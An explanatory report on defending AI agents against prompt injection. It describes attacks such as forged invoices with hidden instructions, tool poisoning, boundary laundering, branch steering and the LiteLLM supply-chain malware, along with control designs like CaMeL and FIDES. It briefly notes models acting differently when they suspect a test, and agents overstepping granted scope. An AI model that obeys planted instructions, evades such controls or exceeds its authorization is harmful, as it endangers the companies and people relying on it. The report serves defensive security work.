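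Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agentic tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists injected instructions may still comply with a malicious user. Cheaper models may also be improving. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5.

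The most recent figures for an adaptive attacker with a stated number of tries come second-hand from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card. The table below shows these figures, which are for coding agents, alongside results from earlier in the report.

| Model | Test conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0% |
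| Gemini 4 Argon | The same benchmark | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | One try; up to 15 tries | 0.2%; 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one underlying model) | Adaptive attacks on coding agents, 200 tries per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same coding tests | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 tries, without safeguards; with safeguards | 78.6%; 57.1% |
| A model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tests | Attacks arriving through tools and external content | 3.77% |

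Only results from the same test are comparable. The Fable figure is about a fifth of the one for Opus 4.8, which suggests progress on coding agents. But if 0.41% is a share of individual tries, 200 tries would still produce nearly one success per scenario on average. OpenAI's figure predates its current models. The sections on prompt injection in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) are the place to start for a company buying one of those models.

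Progress also varies between tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, but that its resistance to attacks on agents generally was broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, says that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic put this under a reassuring headline. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls Argon's resistance to injection "world class" but finds many of the scores in Google's safety report impossible to interpret and some of the comparisons selective.

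The security company PromptArmor disputes that Carbon resists every attack. It says its attacks in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, have succeeded against the leading models of every provider, including Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The claim is plausible, though, because a model can resist every attack in one test and still be vulnerable to one that the test didn't include.

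Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If suspicion also makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, test results will understate the risk in ordinary work. These sources include no measurements of that effect.

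### Can the weakness be repaired?

OWASP's June 2026 report on the security of AI agents describes the weakness as structural. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises the report's reason, which is that there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. David C gave the same reason in 2025. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, also calls the flaw fundamentally architectural.

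This argument is strong evidence that nobody can currently guarantee a model's resistance. A lower benchmark score doesn't refute it, because the score measures how the model tends to behave, not what it could do. But the argument doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. It applies equally to a model that follows half of all injections and to one that follows one in a million, though the first would pose a much greater risk to a company.

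OWASP also associates prompt injection with six of the ten categories on its list of risks for agents. This shows how many kinds of harm an injection can lead to, but not how often it does. According to the article's title, injection drives most failures in production, but the article opens with an attack that didn't require a model to follow an injected instruction. An attack program stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a widely used software package, and uploaded versions with a hidden backdoor.

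The developers' figures are good evidence that recent models resist the attacks in those tests better than older ones did. This matters because many criminals will send the same text to thousands of companies without revising it. The figures are much weaker evidence of how well the models resist an attacker who studies a single target. GPT-5 Mini's results in 2025 illustrate this limit, since a developer who had used only the static attack would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

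The two positions are compatible, and developers don't generally claim to have removed the weakness. Google writes that "no detector catches every injection attempt" and uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which web addresses Gemini can open. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much access a good score justifies. An independent adaptive test of current models could help to settle this if the attackers knew the defences and had months to work, and if the organisers published the number of tries. If very few attacks succeeded, the case for giving agents more access would be much stronger, though the structural argument would still rule out a guarantee.

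The manufacturer's risk depends on the attacker. Suppose its model follows 0.2% of injections, the rate for a single try against Opus 5. At ten ordinary attacks a year, one would succeed about every 50 years. But a criminal with access to the same model could test texts privately until he found one that worked most of the time, and then send it to the company in a single email. The 0.2% average would be almost useless for predicting whether that email would succeed.

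It therefore makes sense to choose a resistant model, and add labels or a repeated request if the company's tests show that they help. A filter on requests to change bank details would catch some crude forgeries and give staff a reason to investigate. If the assistant only sorted invoices into folders, these measures might be enough. Before letting it send payments, the company should add a control that works even when the model treats the forged invoice as genuine.

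## Designing an agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions

A company can build an agent so that text in an invoice cannot start a payment or an email, even if the text completely deceives a model. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They instead ask what useful work an agent can do under stricter limits. Their designs all follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

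### Fixed menus and fixed plans

In the simplest design, developers write a short list of actions, and the model only matches the user's request to one of them. The results go to the user's screen and never return to the model. The invoice assistant's actions might include showing unpaid invoices and paying an approved invoice to the account on record. Text in a PDF can't affect the model's choice because the model never receives the PDF. But this means the assistant can't read an amount or notice that a supplier has sent a credit note, so a clerk or another program has to enter those details.

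A fixed plan lets the agent do more. The model reads the clerk's request and lists the tool calls it will need: open the invoice, look up the supplier, pay, and confirm to the clerk. It reads the invoice only after making this plan. The harness refuses any call that isn't in the plan, so if the PDF contains an instruction to email the company's price list to a stranger, the instruction fails.

However, the model may still fill in the details of each call after reading untrusted text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's entire content. In the accounts department, the plan would guarantee that the assistant makes one payment, but a forged invoice could still determine which account receives it.

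A looser version, called a tool filter, has the model choose its tools at the start and disables the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 20 times against one with the tool filter. Half of those 20 were in the banking tasks, probably because the user's task and the attack often need the same payment tool.

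In another design, a separate model reads each document and can give only a restricted set of answers. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. The separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, but could also have done so by sending a real invoice.

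### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a more general way to separate reading from acting. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them.

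When the clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the privileged model requests the document. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then requests the account number in $VAR1. The controller runs the quarantined model on the invoice's text and stores its answer as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model requests a payment to $VAR2, and the controller fills in the account number when it makes the payment. The privileged model receives none of the invoice's text. The controller may give it an answer instead of a name only if software can verify that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "credit note".

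Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Untrusted text could also make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a website.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a further weakness in the Dual LLM pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the address. The pattern protects the choice of actions (control flow) but not the values that pass from one action to the next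 (data flow).

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", to protect both. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the clerk's request, a simplified version might be:

```
invoice = latest_invoice(supplier="steel fittings")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
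send_payment(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

A program called an interpreter then runs these lines in order. It fetches the invoice and gives it to the quarantined model. That model has no tools and must answer in the format the program specifies, here an amount and an account number. The planning model doesn't see the invoice or the answer.

The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels. The account number came from the invoice, so its label shows that an outsider supplied it. The quarantined model can return a false number, but it can't alter the label, because the interpreter keeps the labels itself.

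Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call's arguments with their labels and allows or denies the call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, reproduce a policy from the banking tasks that lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A refusal need not end the task, since the agent can ask the user instead. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a rule that lets the assistant email known addresses freely but requires it to ask the user about any other.

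The planning model has to write the code that processes a tool's output without having seen any of that output, so it needs an exact description of the format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add such descriptions to every tool in their tests. The quarantined model can be smaller because its task is easier. If the manufacturer ran the quarantined model on its own computers, the company that supplies the planning model would never see the invoices.

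### An invoice with a false account number

Suppose a criminal emails a convincing copy of the steel supplier's invoice. The PDF shows his own account number. It also contains hidden instructions to look up other suppliers' bank details and email them to him.

The hidden instructions fail even without a policy, because the planning model wrote the program before the assistant opened the PDF. The program doesn't look up other suppliers or send any email. The instructions may completely mislead the quarantined model, but it can return only an amount and an account number.

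The false account number is printed on the invoice, so the quarantined model returns it even if it ignores the hidden text. The program then runs as planned and pays the criminal. To prevent this, the manufacturer needs a policy that allows payments only to account numbers from the supplier database. The label on this number shows that it came from a PDF, so the interpreter can refuse the payment or refer it to the clerk.

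That policy would also stop genuine payments made by the same program, because their account numbers come from PDFs too. The planning model would have to replace the last line with two others:

```
supplier = look_up_supplier("steel fittings")
send_payment(account=supplier.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

Now the money can go only to the account on record, but the invoice still determines the amount, so a forged invoice could make the manufacturer overpay the real supplier. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter rule that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would block every invoice here, since the supplier always writes the amount. The manufacturer could instead compare the amount with the purchase order its own staff wrote, and ask the clerk about any difference.

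The policy also relies on the database being correct. If the company labels everything in it as trusted, a false number that staff copied from a supplier's form will pass the check, because the label shows only which system a value came from, not whether anyone phoned the supplier to confirm it.

An attacker may still be able to block a payment, as with a filter that discards whole tool results. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which planted text had replaced the details of a bill, so the agent couldn't pay it.

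The labels for permitted readers limit what can leave the company. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to a supplier using the supplier's email and a file of contracts, and text in the email gets the quarantined model to include a competitor's prices. Only the company's staff may read the contracts, and the draft inherits that restriction, so a policy on outgoing email can block it. The same policy would block a harmless draft made from the same material, because the draft inherits the restrictions on everything the model received, even parts it didn't use.

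### Information-flow control in FIDES

Computer scientists have studied this kind of label tracking, called information-flow control, since the 1970s. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program at the start, but in FIDES the model chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and can react to some of the results.

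Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing its permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and its readers are the people permitted to read both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text based on both.

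Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its arguments.
- The agent may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people permitted to read the data.

The rule about recipients doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what an injection can leak.

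The rule about consequential actions would block an ordinary agent from actions such as payments once it had read a stranger's email, because everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides the parts of a result that would make the conversation untrusted. The model might see an email's date but a variable name in place of its body. Companies can also relax the rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing a message to contain untrusted text.

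Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the hidden text. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the model extracts the meeting details into another hidden variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the agent's next step. The attacker can cause or prevent a calendar event and supply false details for it, but can't make the agent send an email instead. Because the answer comes from untrusted text, the company needs a policy that explicitly accepts it.

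### Security and utility on AgentDojo

Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues as writing that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" while providing strong guarantees. Other researchers later measured how much legitimate work such a system can still do.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 tasks, or 51%. It did best on office tasks, completing 28 of 40, but completed only 6 of the 16 banking tasks. In 22 tasks, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger planning model might improve. Policies appear to account for most of the other 26 failures. If the system had asked the user for approval each time, it would have asked in about a quarter of tasks. The researchers didn't run Haiku without CaMeL, so the 51% doesn't show how much the protection lowered the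 completion rate.

Costa and colleagues did make that comparison for FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks, and the share in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
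| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding data recovered some of the task completions lost to the policies in every group except travel. There, the policies already allowed most actions, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Both models are now old, so the losses may be smaller with current models.

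The researchers counted no successful attacks against any agent with policies, but they excluded attacks that changed the wording of a message without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. They had also labelled as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, so the labels fitted the attacks exactly. A company has to work out for itself which fields an outsider could write to. The result is therefore good evidence that the policies work when the labels are right, but it gives little indication of how often a company would get the labels wrong. The tests didn't include the restricted yes-or-no answers.

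### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Costa and colleagues regard most failures on these tasks as intended, because completing them would require the agent to take orders from untrusted text. If the clerk asked the invoice assistant to do whatever a supplier's letter requests, an assistant designed this way should refuse.

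Other tasks are reasonable but hard to plan in advance. A CaMeL program can handle alternatives, such as paying an invoice or filing a credit note depending on which arrives, if the planning model includes them when it writes the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on legitimate tasks came from committing to a program before a result showed that another step was necessary. In some runs, an agent requested data from one period, received data from another, and carried on. An invoice assistant with the same fault could request March's invoices, receive April's and pay them.

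When a program contains alternative paths, an attacker may also be able to influence which one the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. In agents that operate a computer through its screen, a fake button or hidden page element can lead the agent down a dangerous path that its program already permits. As a partial remedy, the researchers tested redundant checks of what the agent sees. An invoice program that paid anything marked "urgent" immediately and sent everything else for approval would have the same weakness, because a forger could mark a fake invoice "urgent". Developers should therefore include a path only if they would accept an attacker choosing it.

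A permitted answer can also be false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A policy requiring trusted content would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summary of an outsider's email. If the invoice assistant reports that an account number matches the supplier's record, ordinary software should have compared the two numbers.

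### Writing policies and closing side channels

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues list as a limitation of CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for tools that change something, and labelling rules for the outputs of 46 functions, in CaMeL's implementation for AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that designs requiring users to think about security policies make him "deeply nervous". If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they start to agree to everything.

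FIDES controls data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If the assistant emailed only those suppliers whose credit rating had fallen, a supplier that received an email could infer that its rating had fallen. The timing and size of network messages could also reveal information. To prevent all such inferences, the agent would have to avoid almost any visible action after reading private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

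CaMeL has a related flaw, which Garby, Gordon and Sands identified and Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. Suppose a program marks an invoice as "approved", then changes the mark to "rejected" if the invoice lacks an order number. A forger can keep the invoice approved by including an order number. The interpreter may still label the mark as trusted, even though the invoice's text determined it, because no line that copied data from the invoice ran. A better interpreter could track this dependence. Garby and colleagues also showed that when CaMeL retries a task after a policy refuses a call, the pattern of refusals can leak information.

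### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL without policies on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent could call one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address as well.

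The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data and followed their original programs. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents are free to use the result of one call in the next.

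The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request from one agent to another into two parts. The first is a message with instructions that the receiving agent's planning model may read. The second is a set of variables for anything that came from a tool. The planning model can use these variables by name but can't see their contents. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels so that policies still work in the second agent.

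The researchers adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from about nine attacks, all of which used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so the benchmark's attacks are too weak to show how much a defense helps a recent model. None of these runs used policies, so a false account number in a planned payment would have gone through. This suggests that few of the attacks tried to change a value in this way. Multi-CaMeL's structure is stronger evidence for it than these results, because planted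 text never reaches a planning model if the interpreter works correctly.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The design covers only systems in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. Extending it to agents that share a memory or message each other freely would take further work.

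### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so a task may fail at its last step, after the agent has already done the rest. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and marks the values that come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path through those states, then tests rules such as:

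AG(send_payment ⇒ account_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires a trusted account number wherever the program makes a payment. The program that took the account number from the PDF would fail this test before the assistant opened the mailbox. CaMeLoT would then show the planning model the path that broke the rule and prompt it to write a new program. A program that used the supplier database would pass if the company had marked the database as trusted.

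Rules of this kind can also cover the order of events, which is hard to express in a policy that checks one call at a time. The manufacturer could require a purchase-order check before any payment, or a ledger entry at some point afterward. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven such rules on plans for an agent that handles security alerts, with one unsafe plan per rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result illustrates what CaMeLoT adds and isn't a general comparison of the two.

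CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The others depend on facts that may change during the task, such as who can read a shared file when the agent sends it, so CaMeL still has to check those policies as the program runs. CaMeLoT also treats any value as untrusted if its origin isn't certain in advance, so it rejects some safe plans. For example, a calendar note might come from the user or a stranger, and no one can tell which until the program runs.

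## Connecting tools, data and memory with limited access

A rule that accepts account numbers only from the supplier database fails if someone steals the database password or tampers with the program that reads the database. Each tool or data source that the manufacturer connects brings code, text and credentials that an attacker could misuse.

In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in publishing guidance on AI agents. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is the first guidance from these five countries specifically on agents. The agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and TechInformed reports that they recommend starting with low-risk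 tasks. Until methods of evaluating agents mature, the agencies expect them to behave unexpectedly and advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage quoted by the software vendor TinyFish. The manufacturer could follow this advice by having the assistant sort invoices at first, then prepare payments for a clerk to send, and only later send small payments itself.

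### Tool descriptions and servers that change

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. When the harness connects, the server sends the name, description and arguments of each tool, and the harness puts them in the prompt. Whoever writes a description therefore writes part of every prompt, even if the model never calls that tool. In an attack called tool poisoning, the attacker puts instructions to the model in a tool's description. If the manufacturer added a currency converter, the converter's description could include a false rule about using the payment tool, and the clerk might see only the converter's name.

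The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can run malicious code and put text into the model's input. Some developers therefore offer directories of vetted tools, and a company can try other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data. But the server that provides a tool can change after passing these checks. The harness requests the list of tools again at each new connection, and a server can also notify it of changes during a session. The operator of a remote server can also replace a tool's code without changing its description.

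The manufacturer can save the tool descriptions its staff approved and have the harness compare them with what the server sends. Comparing hashes is a convenient way to do this. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and it changes if the text does. If a hash differs, the harness disables the tool until someone has reviewed the new description. This check catches changed descriptions, but not changed code on a remote server or hostile text in a tool's results. If the server runs on the manufacturer's own machines, staff can also pin the software, which means installing one exact version and refusing any other.

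### How attackers reached LiteLLM's users

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers, and many agent tools depend on it. Its compromise in March 2026 began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a malicious release on 19 March. The release affected 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in automated builds. Tags are movable labels, and the attackers pointed existing ones at the malicious code, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. A project that had pinned a tag could therefore receive that code, while one that had pinned a hash would not.

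LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner when building its releases and had not pinned its version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name two other causes: every build step shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner did not need those credentials, but the poisoned version could read them.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programs get their packages. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither upload went through LiteLLM's normal release process, and the project's public source code contained nothing malicious. According to the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the malicious code ran when a program loaded any part of the package. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs every time it starts,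 even when it is running an unrelated program.

The malware collected private keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and command histories. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, it read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to install a back door on every machine.

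An engineer at FutureSearch discovered malware in the LiteLLM package because his computer froze. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* traces the infection to his code editor, which had automatically started an MCP server. The server needed LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so an installation tool fetched the newest one, which the attackers had uploaded minutes before. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes were running. Without the bug, he might not have noticed anything. The attack involved no prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hostile instruction would not have protected him.

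Estimates of the exposure differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the package, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. A company checking its own records should use the widest period, and LiteLLM tells users to check any installation between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

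### Pinning, waiting and signing

LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe because it used pinned packages. But 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions to be installed. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the version and hash of every package a program uses, including the packages those depend on. The installer then rejects anything that doesn't match.

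PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a delay of perhaps three days before installing any new release. PyPI blocked the malicious versions within three hours, so anyone who waited three days would have avoided them. But a cooldown depends on other people finding the malware during the delay. Security researchers scan new packages, but in this case the company that first reported the malware had installed it.

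Pins and delays can also keep a known flaw in place. SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* describes mcp-remote as a tool that connects AI applications supporting only local MCP servers to remote ones. In July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514. When a server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address on the user's computer. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a hostile server could put text in the address that the computer would run as a command.

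The attack could therefore succeed before the model had read any tool descriptions. JFrog (2025) gave the severity as 9.6 out of 10 because the attacker could take over the whole computer. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation on the day of disclosure, but this does not show whether attackers exploited the flaw in the months that followed. Mitchell's *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems* (2025) reported that versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 had the flaw and 0.1.16 fixed it. A company that had pinned 0.1.15 and never updated it would still be vulnerable. It needs to check its pinned versions against published flaws and let security fixes skip the cooldown, as two common update tools do by default.

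After its own experience, FutureSearch moved its MCP server off its users' computers so that a poisoned package could no longer read their files. This is sensible when the company controls the remote machine, but a stranger running it could change the code without notice and would receive whatever data the agent sends. The manufacturer could run its payment server on a separate machine of its own, with a lock file and no other credentials.

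Signing lets a user verify who published a piece of software. After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build and began signing its container images. But on 21 October 2026, its release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which LiteLLM (2026) withdrew the same day. A signature can expose an upload that bypassed the normal release process, as the March uploads did, but not malicious code that the release system itself has signed. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the October version too.

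### What a thief could do with the assistant's credentials

If one of the invoice assistant's tool servers had installed LiteLLM on the morning of the attack, the malware would have copied every credential on that machine. The damage would have depended on what each credential allowed the attackers to do.

The manufacturer has three main ways to give the assistant access. It can provide a shared service account, a company login with a fixed password that works for every task. It can let the assistant use everything that the clerk currently using it can access. Or it can issue a token, a temporary credential, for one task at one service. For the calculation, assume the bank lets the company pay 200,000 euros a day, a clerk may pay 25,000 euros a day, and five working days pass before anyone notices the theft. The clerk has asked the assistant to pay a single 4,000-euro invoice, and the company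 has 300 suppliers.

| Stolen credential | What it opens | Valid for | Most the thief could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Payments to any account, the invoice mailbox and all 300 supplier records | Five days, until the company changes the password | 5 × €200,000 = €1,000,000 |
| The clerk's full access | Payments within her limit, and every mailbox and file she can open | Five days, until the company blocks her login | 5 × €25,000 = €125,000 |
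| Token for the payment service | Payments to any account | Ten minutes | €200,000 |
| Token for one payment | One payment of €4,000 to the steel supplier's account on record | Ten minutes | Nothing, because the money would go to the supplier |

The third row shows that a short expiry time is not enough. Software can send the whole day's limit in ten minutes, so the limits on the payee and the amount protect the money better. The clerk's access exposes less money than the service account but probably more kinds of data, since she may also have personnel files or years of her own correspondence. With the service account, the bank's records also can't show which clerk asked for a payment.

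The same limits help against prompt injection, since an attacker who deceives the model can do only what the model's credentials permit. They would help less if malware stayed on the machine and could keep requesting new tokens. The program that issues tokens should therefore run on a different machine, and take the payee from the supplier database and the amount from the purchase order.

For the invoice in the example, the assistant would receive four credentials: one to read the folder of new invoices, one to look up the steel supplier's record, one to make the single payment, and one to send email only to the address in that record. Each would expire when the task ends.

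Someone still has to decide what a task includes. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find free times in her calendar. The assistant also has access to her email, so it searches her messages, infers that two meetings conflict and writes to a colleague to move one. Her permissions allow every step, but she asked only for free times. The researchers call this authorization drift and note that the agencies' guidance lists a similar problem, scope creep, among the main risks of using agents.

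Their system starts each session with a written grant, which in this case permits reading one calendar and forbids contacting anyone. Software outside the model then checks that the grant permits each new call and that earlier accepted steps support it. A tool's description or the model's explanation isn't enough to show that a call is authorised. A poisoned description may still mislead the model, but it can't expand what the grant permits.

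In a test of 1,248 simulated tasks, 1,008 contained a step that the system should have blocked. It missed none of them, while the best simpler method missed 509. Zhang and colleagues built those tasks from the same kinds of drift that their rules address, so their second test is more informative. On plans written by a language model, the system blocked 92.8% of the cases it should have, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative. However, it treats the original grant as correct, so it would not detect a grant that the company had made too broad.

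Narrow grants are also inconvenient for recurring work. The Frontier Model Forum mentions an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day and would lose much of its benefit if it had to ask for permission each time. The invoice assistant can avoid most of this inconvenience because software can create the grant from the clerk's request and the purchase order.

### OAuth and the MCP authorization rules

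OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. When the clerk connects the assistant to the invoice mailbox, her browser opens the mail provider's own login page, which lists the permissions, called scopes, that the assistant is requesting. She logs in and approves them. The provider sends back a one-time code, and the harness exchanges it for an access token, which it attaches to later requests. The mail service checks the token's scopes and expiry date on each request. The model never needs to receive the token, and the company can cancel it without changing the clerk's password.

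This is called delegated access, because the assistant acts for the clerk. The assistant should also have its own identity, so that the mail provider's log shows which actions the clerk took and which the assistant took for her. Delegated access can still be broad. A scope for reading mail often covers an entire mailbox, so the manufacturer should use a mailbox that contains only invoices.

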